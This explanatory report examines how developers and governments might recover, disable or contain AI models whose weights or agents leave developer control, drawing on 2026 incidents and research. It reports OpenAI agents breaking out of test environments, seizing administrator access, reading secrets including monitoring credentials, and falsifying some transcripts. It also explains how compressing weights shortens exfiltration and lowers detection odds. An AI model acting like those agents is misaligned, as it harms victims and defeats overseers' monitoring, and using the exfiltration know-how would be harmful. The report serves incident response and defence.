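# Recovering, disabling or losing an AI model that has left its developer's control

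## What leaves a developer's hands, and what stays

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their most capable AI models on computers they control, so they can switch them off. They largely lose that power once someone else has a copy of the model's files, or once the model has copied itself to machines outside their control. A developer, a court or a government may then try to recover the copy, disable it, or limit the harm it does. How much they can achieve depends on which parts of the AI system have left the developer's control.

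### The parts of a running model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they "encode the core capabilities" of the model, according to a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute. They are stored as ordinary files. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Producing them is expensive because it takes computing time, collected and processed data, and a lot of engineering. Someone who obtains the finished weights can in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it, according to *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government would detect and respond to AI-related threats.

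Weights do nothing until a computer runs them, a process called inference. The computer loads the weights into memory, turns the user's text into numbers, and runs those numbers through the weights to predict the next fragment of text. It then adds that fragment to the text and repeats the process. Inference does not change the weights, so nothing carries over from one request to the next unless other software stores the earlier text and sends it in again.

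That other software is the harness. For a plain chatbot, it does little more than store the conversation. For an agent, a model that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction, the harness also holds the instructions, stores notes, runs the commands the model writes, feeds back the results and prompts the model for the next step, sometimes for days.

Most people use hosted models. They send and receive text over a network, while the weights stay on computers the developer controls. Inside the company, the parts of an agent usually run on separate machines too, with inference on one set, the harness on another, and the agent's commands on a third that is isolated from the rest. An agent that escapes this isolation can do a lot of damage without reaching the weights, but its model still runs on the inference machines, which the developer can turn off.

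The developer of an open-weight model has given up that switch on purpose, by publishing the weights for anyone to download. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* explains that such models attract users because they can run them on their own machines, keep sensitive material in-house and pay a fraction of what the leading hosted models cost.

### Why a copied file differs from a stolen object

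When a thief copies a model's weights, both the thief and the developer have them, whereas a museum no longer has a stolen painting.

A thief copies the model file and leaves the original in place, so the developer may discover the theft late or never. Getting the file back achieves little, because the developer still has it. The developer wants every other copy destroyed, which is very hard to verify from outside because a holder who surrenders one drive may have kept another. Shutting down the developer's own servers would not stop a stolen copy from running, and it would cut off paying customers.

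Many of a hosted model's safeguards stay behind because they are separate programs on the developer's computers. OpenAI, for instance, screens out dangerous cybersecurity requests before they reach its models, and offers customers a second model that reviews an agent's riskier commands before they run. A weights file contains neither. It does contain whatever reluctance to help with harmful requests the developer trained into the model, but an attacker who has the weights can cheaply remove that by further training, as *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) argued. The attacker also lacks the developer's harness, hardware and later updates, unless those were stolen too. The developer can test its own copy to learn what the stolen one can do.

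### Four situations that people confuse

*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* describes three ways weights can end up outside the company: an outsider or an insider steals them, the model copies itself to an external server, or the company publishes them. Much of what the press calls a leak or an escape is none of these. In April 2026, a small group in a private online forum was reportedly able to use Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had opened only to selected testers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Fortune's article on the same event, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), called this access a leak in its headline. Three months later, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while running on OpenAI's own machines. *AISN #78*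 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, described models "escaping" internal testing.

Both words suggest that a model is now somewhere else, but no public evidence shows that the weights moved in either case. The table separates the four situations by where the weights are and who, if anyone, is in charge of them.

| Situation | What "recover" means | What "disable" means | What "misuse" means |
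|---|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders use a hosted model without permission.** The weights stay with the developer. | The developer takes back the accounts or passwords. It cannot take back the answers the outsiders already have. | The developer closes the access route or, at worst, takes the model offline. | Outsiders put harmful requests to the model. These still pass through whatever filters and logs the developer has in place. |
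| **Agents exceed their permitted bounds while running on the developer's computers.** The weights stay with the developer. | The developer regains control of its own systems, and the victims regain theirs. | The developer stops the runs, then helps clear away programs and accounts the agents left on other people's machines. | The harm comes from the agents' own actions. No human need have wanted it. |
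| **A third party holds the weights.** The developer has them too. | Somebody persuades or compels the holder to give up or delete every copy. | Somebody cuts the holder off from computing hardware, or a lock that the developer built in beforehand does its work. | The holder runs the model without the developer's filters, retrains it or passes it on. |
| **Copies run and spread without a human holder.** The developer has the weights too. | Responders have nobody to sue or bargain with. They must find each machine that stores a copy and erase it. | Responders stop copies faster than new ones appear, then remove those that remain. | The copies do harm in pursuing whatever task they have. Anyone who finds a copy may also take it for their own use. |

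In the upper two rows, only the developer has the weights, so it can disable the model if it notices the problem and is willing to act. In the lower two, the weights are elsewhere, and the developer needs other people's cooperation or the force of law. In the last row, there is no obvious person or organization to enforce the law against. Planners for that case distinguish containment, which means stopping the copies from acting or spreading, from neutralization, which means removing or permanently disabling the remaining copies so that containment can end. A developer that catches an agent misbehaving on its own servers can often do both with one command.

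One situation can turn into another. An agent that breaks out of its test environment might then reach the machines that hold the weights. A thief might put a stolen model into a harness, give it a task and then lose track of it. Some cases fit more than one row. An agent could move its harness, notes and stolen login details to an outside computer and keep requesting inference from the developer's servers, where the weights would remain. The developer could end the episode by cancelling the logins, if it could tell the agent's requests from everyone else's.

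Even when a hosted model's weights are well guarded, its outputs leave the developer's control. A rival can train another model on those outputs, a method called distillation, which passes on some of the original's abilities without transferring its weights.

### The public record of weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The report drew on more than 100 experts and had an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no confirmed case since.

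That finding concerns theft, but weights have also spread against a developer's wishes in other ways. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later they were circulating on a public file-sharing network. The leak came from someone who was allowed to have the files, or someone close to them, and didn't require breaking into Meta.

In May 2026, attackers tampered with TanStack, a widely used open-source software library, and used it to reach two OpenAI employees' devices. They took a limited number of credentials from the company's code repositories, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached its production systems or its intellectual property, which would include model weights.

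A company can usually say at most that it has found no evidence of theft. Copying a model leaves the original in place, a competent intelligence service would try not to leave traces, and a company that did find traces might have reasons to keep quiet. The public record therefore supports the claim that no theft has become public, but it is much weaker evidence that none has happened.

People who work in the field still worry about theft. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank what would do most for AI security. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as most important, and tamper-resistant hardware to protect weights was also in the top ten. Several of the authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services,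 and RAND sent the paper to independent reviewers for that reason. The ranking reflects experts' concerns and is not evidence that a theft has happened.

The same experts rated it highly cost-effective to study how an AI system might attack the infrastructure that hosts it. In a partial example from July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's own cloud infrastructure, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. There is no confirmed report of weights leaving by that route, but a misbehaving agent on a developer's machines could use it to copy itself to someone else's.

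### Whether the copy is the same agent

Suppose the weights did turn up on a stranger's server. Many people would say that the AI had escaped, and they might be wrong.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask how the law could tell one AI agent from another when something goes wrong. They imagine a phone app that offers to speed up a user's home internet connection. The user agrees, and the agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of the copies consult another company's model, while a cluster of small open-source agents probes nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI visits the user because something in the group used a defense contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which AI did it, or even whether there was one AI actor, eighteen, or more.

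The difficulty, in their analysis, is locating an AI's goals. A person's goals come with a body, so a penalty on the body reaches whoever has the goals. An AI has no equivalent. Its hardware doesn't qualify, because a single conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world. Neither does the model or a running instance of it, because a cluster of AI entities may share one goal or work against each other. An AI's goals come from a mixture of its training, its standing instructions, the user's requests and its accumulated memories.

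Arbel and colleagues' argument about liability also applies to theft. The weights contain only one part of that mixture, the results of training. The instructions, notes and half-finished work that made up a particular agent are in the harness, so a thief who copies only the weights gets the model without the agent. The copy would have the same abilities and many of the same habits, but it would do a different job under the thief's instructions.

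After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran the same kind of security test and measured how readily a model attacked computer systems it was not supposed to attack. The tendency could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. The figure is OpenAI's own and covers one kind of test, but it suggests that an agent's conduct can depend heavily on things outside the weights. OpenAI also found that agents running on a different model had picked up key material and code left behind by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. In effect, the earlier agents' work continued under a different model without any transfer of weights.

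The weights still matter, because they carry habits learned in training. OpenAI's investigation also found that training had rewarded some of the models involved for probing and exploiting their surroundings when the proper tools failed, and that this behavior grew more frequent over one of the training runs. A copy of the weights in a new harness is a new agent in Arbel and colleagues' sense, but it may well do the same things when it gets stuck.

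A responder trying to establish whether a model is still out there therefore has to check for copies of the weights, running instances, and any instructions and credentials that would let a person or another model resume the work. Even after responders delete every stray copy of the weights, another model could continue the work using an agent's surviving notes and logins. Stopping every running agent is also not enough if the weights remain on a disk, because someone could run the model again.

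Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identification ties an AI's action to a responsible human, while thick identification sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a sanction falls on the one that acted. Investigators mostly need thin identification when a third party holds stolen weights, because there is a person to find. If copies spread without a holder, the search for a responsible human may lead only to the developer or an early victim. Responders then need to know whether the copies work together and whether stopping one changes what the others do.

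Their remedy is the "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AIs run, and that acts only through a secure digital certificate. They expect AIs to guard their A-corp's resources, because any goal requires computing power and an AI would lawfully hold that power through its A-corp. A copy on hijacked hardware already has computing power and does not need a certificate. The scheme could expose such copies only if the owners of computing hardware refused to run any AI without a certificate, and it would still miss copies running without the owners' knowledge.

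## Stopping whatever still runs on the developer's computers

A developer that still has the only copy of the weights must notice an incident and decide how much to switch off. In the most serious case of 2026, noticing and deciding took weeks, but the developer began switching things off within hours.

In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, set out an early plan for dealing with hosted models that turn out to be dangerous after release. They based it on incident-response practice in cybersecurity. The developer can block particular users, limit how often people query the model, remove a capability, forbid a use, or shut the model down. They also advised developers to agree with business customers beforehand that such restrictions or a shutdown may happen. The plan does not cover open-weight models.

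### The first steps, and the choice at each

A responder first has to establish which of the four situations has arisen, and the victim of an attack often cannot tell. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the July break-in before the company knew which model was responsible. It could have been a hosted model that someone had tricked, which its host could have switched off, or an open-weight model running on the attacker's own machines. Hugging Face closed the holes and rebuilt the affected machines without waiting to find out. A developer that gets an alarm from its own network has a harder choice, because assuming the worst every time will halt a lot of legitimate work, but assuming that a test is merely behaving oddly may leave a real intrusion running.

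Next the responder preserves the logs, since later steps can destroy them. Copying evidence first gives the agents more time to act, but shutting everything down first may erase records that exist only on the running machines. Pausing a run, where the software allows it, avoids much of this conflict. Preserved evidence helped OpenAI's staff connect their investigation to Hugging Face's. On July 20, they found Hugging Face login details among files they had saved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage.

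Logs are only useful if the agents cannot alter them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research examined the agents' transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. Both findings could be true if the agents falsified some records and not others, but a responder would be wise to keep a second log on a system the agents cannot reach.

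Investigators also have to read the logs, and Hugging Face wanted an AI model to sort its more than 17,000 recorded events. The hosted models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's questions about attack code from an attacker's. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an incident.

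Responders can revoke only the credentials (passwords and digital keys that open other systems) they know were stolen, which keeps other services running. Replacing every credential also disables stolen ones that nobody has found yet, but it breaks a lot of legitimate software for a while. Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials and then began a wider replacement as a precaution. OpenAI had revoked its agents' credentials on July 5, but it let cybersecurity tests resume on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. If responders revoke credentials without stopping the agents, the agents have a reason to look for another way in.

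Stopping inference is more certain, and the choice between a targeted and a full stop matters most here. A targeted stop spares customers and unrelated research, but the developer must be able to separate the dangerous use from the rest. A full stop does not require that, but it cuts off everyone, which may mean hundreds of millions of people for a popular model.

The developer then checks whether a copy of the weights has got out. Outbound traffic from the machines that store them is an obvious place to look, because weights are large. One private file that the agents took in July was 731 megabytes, and a terabyte of weights would be about 1,400 times that size. Anyone measuring the traffic should be able to see such a large transfer, even if it is encrypted. After the incident, OpenAI added detection based on data volume to its research network. If the search finds nothing, the developer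 can leave the weights in place and resume work, or lock them down anyway and accept the delay.

The difficulty in warning the people affected is usually deciding when to do it. An early warning lets them change their passwords, but it may contain mistakes or accuse the wrong party. Investigators sometimes delay warnings to avoid alerting a human attacker, but this reason mostly doesn't apply when the attackers are the developer's own agents and the developer has already stopped them.

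### April: outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic intended Claude Mythos Preview for about 40 companies in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity program. A group of outsiders reportedly gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it, and one of them was a contractor for the company. Quiroz-Gutierrez, relaying Bloomberg's reporting on April 23, wrote that the group had used the model continuously since that day, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access.

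Anthropic told Bloomberg it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment. That wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the problem from outside, although it may have known more than it told reporters. The group had the model from launch day until at least the time of Bloomberg's report. The coverage gives no date for when access ended, so outsiders can't tell how long Anthropic took to act once it knew.

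A targeted stop should have been easy here, because Anthropic ran the model and could cancel the vendor's access. The difficulty was noticing that it needed to. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access. Anthropic could see requests coming through a vendor, but the vendor may have been better able to tell who was sending them.

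### June: a government order takes two models offline

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both were offline three days later.

US officials called Anthropic at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, and reportedly gave it 90 minutes to pull its AI models, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*, which cites Axios. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), a source familiar with the company also gave the 90-minute figure and said there had been no earlier word of a national security threat. The models stayed up past that deadline. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a formal order arrived at 5:21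 p.m. and that it was disabling both models, Fable and Mythos, for all customers. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 a.m. in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, so the stop came within about seven hours of the order.

The order was a letter from the Commerce Department, which administers US export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as an "is informed" letter, which the department can use to privately notify one company that it needs a license for a particular export. This one required a license before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States or working at Anthropic. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

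The order's legal basis is doubtful. The export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a limited set of countries, although the letter applied to foreigners from every country. Commerce could argue that access amounts to release because users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay considers that a stretch, because the department has not treated merely potential access to a technology as release, but it accepts that giving a foreigner access to the weights themselves probably would count. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the export-control bureau told Congress the order had gone out without an interagency review and said the law did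 not require one.

The two sides also disagree about the reason for the order. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had played down the problem and refused to fix it. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and revealed no capability that other public models lacked. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said that officials had also acted because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the order. No public evidence settles whether the suspicion was correct. If it was, the order was partly a response to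 unauthorized use of a hosted model.

Restoring the models took much longer than removing them. On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, after its secretary, Howard Lutnick, determined that the safeguards were adequate (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown. In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time.

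That filter also refuses harmless coding requests more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company's tests found that several weaker models, including a competitor's open-weight one, could identify the same vulnerabilities, though Anthropic had an interest in that result. The shutdown left customers without the model for nearly three weeks and, if the result holds, removed little that a determined attacker could not get elsewhere.

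### July: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were supposed to be working on isolated cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. METR estimates that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The times below are in UTC and come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. The time of the last action at Hugging Face comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes Hugging Face's account.

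| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alarm. On-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal software service. They take it offline and revoke credentials. |
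| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| July 11, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. |
| July 13, 14:14 | The agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face follows its decision to cut network access. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it. |
| July 19, 12:03 | A new alarm sounds at OpenAI. |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs. |
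| July 20 | OpenAI connects the two incidents and tells Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |
| July 23 | OpenAI's staff report that every run of this family of models is down and its weights are locked. |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference for the main model involved and for models derived from it. |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds one more saved version from the same family and shuts it down. |

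Hugging Face noticed the attack first and fought it off without OpenAI's help. The agents had been inactive at Hugging Face for six days when OpenAI stopped its test runs. Hugging Face learned whose agents they were nine days after they first ran commands on its servers. Part of the attack had also wound down because many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, and METR could not find out why.

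OpenAI had several chances to stop earlier. A team saw the message board in late May, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July 5 response did not know about the board or grasp what it meant. The June 27 decision is harder to excuse, because the staff on call knew that agents were passing messages and using an internal service to reach other parts of the network, and they let the test continue. Their interpretation was defensible, though, because agents are supposed to hack things in such an exercise. OpenAI began its general stop 22 days after that decision.

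Even a few hours' delay mattered on July 19. In the five and a half hours between the alarm and the first stops, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring, and took full control of a machine outside their test environment. On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

OpenAI first stopped one kind of test, then widened the stop over the following days to the whole family of models. This delayed some of OpenAI's most important training runs, and in late August the company was still holding back the release of its next model, Astra, Axios reported. A quick, narrow stop in June might have been less disruptive, although it would also have interrupted a test that the staff on duty considered normal.

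OpenAI has reported no theft of weights in this incident, but it has not explicitly ruled one out. The agents took over the research cluster that ran the virtual machines for their commands. These virtual machines are normally separate from the machines that hold the weights. OpenAI nevertheless deactivated and encrypted the main model (OpenAI, 2026), moved the family's saved versions to restricted storage, deleted the copies in their old locations and began changing the encryption keys. These precautions protect the weights against later theft, but they would not affect a copy that had already been taken.

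Axios reported that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing before release.

### A pause within 30 minutes

OpenAI has since changed how its staff must respond to alarms. Automated monitors check the models' written reasoning and actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alarms page people at any hour. If the paged teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

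The rule requires on-call staff to have a clear reason to let a suspicious run continue. In June, they could let one continue because they saw no clear need to stop it. False alarms will interrupt some legitimate research, but staff can resume a paused run, and agents left running can do harm quickly. In July, the agents gained administrator access across several Hugging Face clusters less than 13 hours after they began running code on one of its servers.

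OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is a weak test of the monitors because OpenAI improved them during the investigation by studying this incident, and the next one may look different. The 30-minute limit also starts only when a monitor detects something, so it would not have helped in April, when outsiders misused the model and the first public sign was a news story.

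The June and July cases are good evidence that a developer can switch off a hosted model within hours of deciding to. Neither case has been shown to involve a copy held elsewhere, so they provide no evidence about stopping one. Although OpenAI owned all the computers it had to search in July and could stop any of them, it did not find the last known version of the model family until July 29.

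## What it takes to run a stolen model, and how long it stays ahead

Someone who has stolen a model's weights still needs computers with enough memory to load them, software to run them, and people who can make it all work together. Estimating those needs helps a responder narrow down who might be using the copy. The responder also needs to know how long the copy will matter, because open-weight models keep catching up with earlier hosted ones.

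### From parameters to a daily bill

Each number in a model's weights is a parameter. The size of the file depends on how many parameters there are and how many bits the file uses for each:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Developers often train a model at 16 bits per parameter, then round the parameters to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, usually with little loss of quality. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits.

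A model can produce text at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models. A common server has eight Nvidia H100 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 gigabytes in total. That is enough for the 4-bit version of the trillion-parameter model, with 140 gigabytes left for the text the model is working on, but not for the 8-bit version. A holder could keep some of the weights in cheaper memory, but the model would then run very slowly.

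The largest open-weight models no longer fit on a single server. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has three trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). The leading American companies rarely publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi's size gives some idea of how large a stolen model might be.

Renting the hardware is fairly cheap. In mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The table applies both prices to whole servers. It includes only the memory needed to hold the weights, so a busy service would need more memory.

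| Parameters | Bits each | File size | Eight-H100 servers | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 16 | 2 TB | 4 | $2,100–2,710 |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1 TB | 2 | $1,050–1,360 |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 0.5 TB | 1 | $530–680 |
| 3 trillion | 8 | 3 TB | 5 | $2,630–3,390 |
| 3 trillion | 4 | 1.5 TB | 3 | $1,580–2,030 |

Newer chips cost more. Сизов (2026) reported in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* that Nvidia's B200 rented for $6.62 to $8.92 an hour in early December, depending on the price index, and that both indexes had risen by at least 20% in three months.

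The hosted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro produces about 77 tokens (fragments of text) per second, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a page of measurements from an independent testing firm. One request running around the clock at that speed would yield about 6.7 million tokens a day, or roughly five million words. If three rented servers could match that speed, each million tokens would cost the holder about $240, compared with the $10 Moonshot charges.

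The difference arises because a well-run server handles many requests at once. At these prices, the holder would have to keep about two dozen requests running all day to match Moonshot's price for output. Companies that do this well can get costs very low. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026), by Ornn, a firm that sells data on computing prices, put the cost of running open-weight models on fully used rented hardware at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens. That range covers various models, and one the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro could cost more.

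Saving money is therefore a poor reason to steal a model, and it is becoming a worse one. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the price of renting chips rose in 2026 while the price of tokens fell. Phillips attributes the fall to cheap open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A holder who pays more to run a private copy probably wants something they can't easily buy, such as use of the model without its developer watching, or abilities the developer hasn't put on sale.

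### Compression gives defenders less time

A thief has to move the file before running it, and its size helps the defender notice. Compression weakens that advantage.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how small a model could become and still be worth having. Companies that compress models for everyday use seldom go below a quarter of the 16-bit size, because the compressed model has to work well without further training. A thief can accept much more damage from compression while moving the model, then repair it with further training.

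The study's best evidence comes from Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model. Brown and colleagues compressed it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, which they call 16-fold compression, although their figures work out at about 14. They then trained the restored model on a billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the amount used in its original training. It scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%, compared with 56.5% before compression. Random weights given the same training scored no better than guessing, so the model's knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

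A larger model, Qwen2-7B, lost more, with its score falling from 70.5% to 61.2% at a seventh of its original size and to 48.5% at about a tenth. It had only 50 million tokens of repair training, which may explain some of the difference. Brown and colleagues nevertheless suspect that bigger models are easier to compress, and suggest that 160-fold compression might be possible for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. They base the 160-fold figure on how little the numbers in the file changed, and did not test whether the compressed model could still answer questions.

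Fourteenfold compression with little loss has been demonstrated for one small model. The study did not compress a trillion-parameter model or give a restored model a long task as an agent, where small errors can add up. It is still reasonable to worry that large models could be compressed as much with similarly little loss.

If it did carry over, a trillion-parameter model would shrink to about 144 gigabytes. A developer that measures outgoing data could still catch a transfer of that size, but an alarm set at one terabyte would not go off.

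Compression also shortens the time in which a developer can notice a slow transfer. At a fixed rate, 16-fold compression cuts a 160-day transfer to 10 days. Brown and colleagues assume that the developer has a 0.1% chance of noticing the transfer each day, which adds up to a 15% chance over 160 days and 1% over 10 days. A more watchful developer, with a 5% chance each day, would almost certainly notice the longer transfer but would have only a 40% chance of noticing the shorter one.

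Some of the assumptions behind these percentages favor the thief. The calculation leaves out the computing work of compressing the model, which a developer might notice on its own machines. It also assumes that the daily chance of detection stays the same no matter how much the thief does. In the study, training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Strict limits on how much data may leave the servers look more useful, because they lengthen the transfer whatever the file's size.

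Compression does not reduce the hardware requirements in the table, because the holder must unpack the file before using the model. The repair training also needs more memory than ordinary use.

### What a state, a rival and a criminal group would lack

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Tse, Galeev and colleagues, argues that the risk of misuse of the largest open-weight models comes mostly from well-resourced actors, because running and retraining such models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Some of the framework's contributors work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and has an interest in that conclusion. The conclusion also holds better for retraining than for running, because three servers cost less than $2,100 a day, which a small business could afford for a while.

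Expertise is harder to rent than chips. Besides the weights, the holder needs code that arranges them into the right layers, a table that converts text into numbers and back, and serving software that spreads the work across many chips. Developers of open-weight models publish the code and the table, and free serving software usually supports the well-known models. For a hosted model with an unpublished design, a thief has to steal these pieces too or work them out. A responder should check whether the code that runs the model was taken along with the weights, since having it could save the holder weeks.

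People who have everything needed to run the same model still differ in how well they can run it. Moonshot sells a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that is two to three times faster than the standard one at double the price (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A thief who can only run a stolen model slowly can still use it, but has to rent more hardware to do the same amount of work.

**A state** with its own AI industry would have the least trouble. It can take over data centers and call in engineers from domestic companies. It can also keep the copy on a closed network for a few uses, such as finding software vulnerabilities, which leaves outsiders little to detect. Chip restrictions on the scale of recent US rules can limit how many copies a state runs for its army or ministries, but they can't plausibly deny it three servers with eight H100s each. Those rules limit sales of advanced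 chips to data centers serving Chinese users, and the head of one cloud company estimated that this might return about a gigawatt of computing capacity to the market, according to Сизов. The three servers draw about 30 kilowatts, roughly a thirty-thousandth of that amount.

**A rival AI company** probably has the best staff for running a stolen model, because its engineers run similar models every day. It already has serving software and a harness, though a model trained to work in one harness may do worse in another. It would lack the original training data and methods, which it might want more than the model itself. Customers and competitors might recognize the stolen model if the company sold access to it, so the company would be more likely to study the copy in private or train its own models on the outputs. Responders might then notice only that the company's next model improved faster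 than expected.

**A criminal group** can find hardware to rent. China's rental market for accelerators is large enough that SMM (2026), which publishes commodity prices, started a daily index for it in September, with a server of eight H100s as the standard unit. Renting three such servers costs roughly $47,000 to $61,000 a month, which a successful extortion gang could pay. But the group may have nobody who has run a model across several servers, although it could hire someone or get help from another AI model. A rental company may also ask who the customer is, which could expose the group. Unless the group has plenty of work for the stolen model, it will pay far more per token than it would for a hosted one.

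None of the three would get the developer's later updates. Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 by early December, so a copy taken in June would now be two versions behind. These comparisons hold only if the holder can read the file, which may not be possible if the developer encrypted the weights to work only on particular hardware.

### How long open-weight models take to catch up

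Anyone can legally download an open-weight model for free, and its developer can't monitor or switch off that copy, just as with a stolen model. The holder of a stolen model therefore keeps an advantage, at most, roughly until an open-weight model becomes about as capable.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a single index of benchmark scores to measure how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. No stronger open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the delay had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research institute Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average delay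 of four months since January 2026, up from three months in its earlier estimate.

Together these suggest a delay of three to four months in late 2026, but there is evidence that public scores overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a delay of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, sometimes by accident, and open-weight developers may do so more than others. If private tests still show about twice the delay, the estimate for late 2026 rises to six to eight months.

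The delay also depends on the date and the choice of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the delay for successive record-setting open-weight models at 2.2 to 9.8 months. The longest delay is for DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, which that analysis matches with Claude 3 Opus. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, used different tests and matched the same model with GPT-4o, which was then about seven months old.

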